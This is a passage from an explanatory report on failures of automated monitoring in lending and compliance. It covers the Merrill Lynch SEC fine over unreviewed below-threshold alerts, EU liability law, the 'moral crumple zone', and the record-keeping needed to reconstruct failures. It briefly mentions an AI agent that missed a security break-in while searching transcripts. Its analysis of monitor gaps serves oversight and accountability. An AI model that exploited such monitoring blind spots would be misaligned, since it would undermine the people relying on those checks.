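The notice describes Starling's system as automated screening and does not call it AI. In a 2026 case, the SEC fined Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, $7.5 million for failing to file many suspicious activity reports, The Manila Times (2026) reported. Merrill relied on its parent's monitoring software, which grouped alerts and gave each group a numerical risk score, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

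Staff reviewed only the groups that scored above a threshold. By April 2020, according to Private Banker International, an internal analysis had found that some of the groups below the threshold deserved a report. Merrill did not review those groups during the period the SEC examined, which ended in September 2024.

The imaginary lender did not know what its monitor was missing, whereas in this case somebody had checked below the threshold and found cases that deserved a report. Sampling unflagged files is good practice, but the firm must then act on what it finds, and ignoring a finding leaves it worse off than having none. The case also shows that a firm can be held responsible for a monitor that its parent or a sister company runs on its behalf.

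In October 2026 the parent company, Bank of America, received over $1.21 billion in US penalties for money-laundering control failures and late reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026). It is unclear whether the same software contributed.

Press accounts of the Merrill case do not say that the software used AI, so the case is only a rough guide to how a supervisor would treat the failure of a language model. A clearer failure of AI monitoring occurred outside finance in 2026, when the AI agent that Anthropic used to search for security incidents overlooked a set of transcripts and so missed a fourth break-in.

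### What the applicants can claim

Fines do not compensate customers, who have to discover that something went wrong before they can seek compensation. Each of the 6,300 applicants knows only about their own refusal. If 2% of all refused applicants ask for a human review, the lender gets about 202 requests a day, two of them from the wrongly refused warehouse workers. A reviewer might well correct those two without noticing a pattern. Sorting appeals by occupation and type of contract would give the lender a better chance of seeing it.

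Applicants who do find out may consider suing the companies that made the software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The preamble, printed in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, including when customers use the software over the internet.

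The directive has several rules that would suit a victim of a failed monitor:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
- If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts in deciding whether it is defective.
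- A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it because somebody else, such as a bank employee, also made a mistake.

But the directive compensates only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, pure economic loss or discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. An applicant who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate has suffered only economic loss. One who developed depression after losing a house could in theory claim, because medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but would still have to persuade a court that a credit model can be unsafe in the directive's sense.

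The directive would matter more for AI agents. If a bank sold a personal assistant under its own name and the assistant deleted a customer's family photographs, the bank could be liable as the manufacturer. But the directive would not cover the loss if the assistant sent the customer's savings to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

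The lender cannot use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim. It has to rely on its contracts with the two suppliers.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI liability directive, for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that the defendant's conduct had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise. Credit scoring is high-risk, so the applicants might have obtained the monitor's test data this way. They would still have needed a national rule that compensates people for a refused loan. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that claims based on fault therefore generally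 fall under national law, which differs between member states.

The withdrawal is still controversial. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply is incomplete for the warehouse workers, because the Act sets rules for how companies build and use a credit model but does not itself entitle applicants to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about another difficulty, how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

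### Blame without control

The lender's internal inquiry would probably start with the employee who closed the alert, because that is the only name in the log. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system, despite having had little control over its failure, absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over from a system that normally did most of the flying.

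Disciplining the employee would let the lender close its inquiry without asking why it bought a monitor trained on data from the same years as the model. Green similarly warns that an organisation can blame its reviewers when an algorithm fails.

Others argue that a firm should name a responsible person because people prepare better for failures that they will have to explain. Starling offers some evidence for this. After the bank broke the ban on high-risk accounts, a consultancy found that its senior managers had different ideas about which of them was responsible for the ban. As a result, no single person had enough authority and oversight to make it work. Nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems that the ban existed. This is a fairly direct example of what can happen when no one person is in charge, although it is one consultancy's explanation after the event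 and concerns the ban, not the sanctions screening.

Elish's criticism is about people with little control, so the lender can answer much of it by naming someone who has control. Unlike the employee on duty, the head of operations could have asked for refusal rates by occupation, paid for a daily sample of unflagged files, or declined to buy a monitor without test data. For AI agents, EthicAI proposes naming an accountable person for each class of action, such as sending payments or changing customer records, so that a firm can find out within minutes who is responsible.

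A senior manager can also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. If the board refuses to fund sampling and the vendor withholds its tests, the manager is responsible for the monitor but doesn't control it. The manager's best protection is a dated record of what they asked for and who refused it. A supervisor could also use that record to identify the people who made the decision.

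### Records for reconstructing a failure

An outsider who investigates months later needs to know what the monitor was checking, what it produced and how people responded. The table lists the records that would have helped in the cases above.

| What the outsider asks | Record that would answer | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| What was the monitor set to check? | Every setting and threshold, with the date of each change and who approved it | Starling's software covered 39 of 3,088 entries |
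| Was it working? | Daily counts of cases checked and alerts raised, by customer group | Starling's software had raised no sanctions alerts about individuals for seven months |
| What happened to this applicant? | The data as the model received them, and the versions and outputs of both model and monitor | The model marked the applicant down for a fixed-term contract |
| Why did someone close the alert? | The reason, the evidence considered, and the person or program that closed it | Whether the lender's employee had asked the vendor |
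| What did the firm know? | Test results and samples of unflagged cases, with the date each manager received them | Some low-scoring groups at Merrill deserved a report |
| What did the suppliers know? | Test data, update notices and replies to the firm's questions | The monitor had learned from the same years as the model |

A firm that relies on human review should record what the reviewer did in each case. According to EthicAI, the UK data protection regulator asks for such records in its draft guidance of March 2026, and says that occasional checks do not make human involvement meaningful because they leave some decisions unchecked. A British lender that reviews only a sample of decisions should therefore expect the regulator to treat the rest as solely automated.

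The records must last long enough to serve as evidence. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A refused borrower may take just as long to discover that something went wrong. If the lender deleted its logs after six months, the minimum that the AI Act generally sets for firms outside finance, they could be gone before anyone complained. But data protection law limits how long a lender may keep details about people it turned away, so the lender should set a retention period in advance and restrict who can open the files.

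The lender should hold its own copy of the records, because a vendor in a dispute has a reason to delay providing them. It should also store each output at the time of the decision, because vendors retire old versions of their models and the lender may then be unable to rerun a refused application. To test its records, the lender could ask an auditor to pick ten refusals from the previous year and explain each one using only the files.
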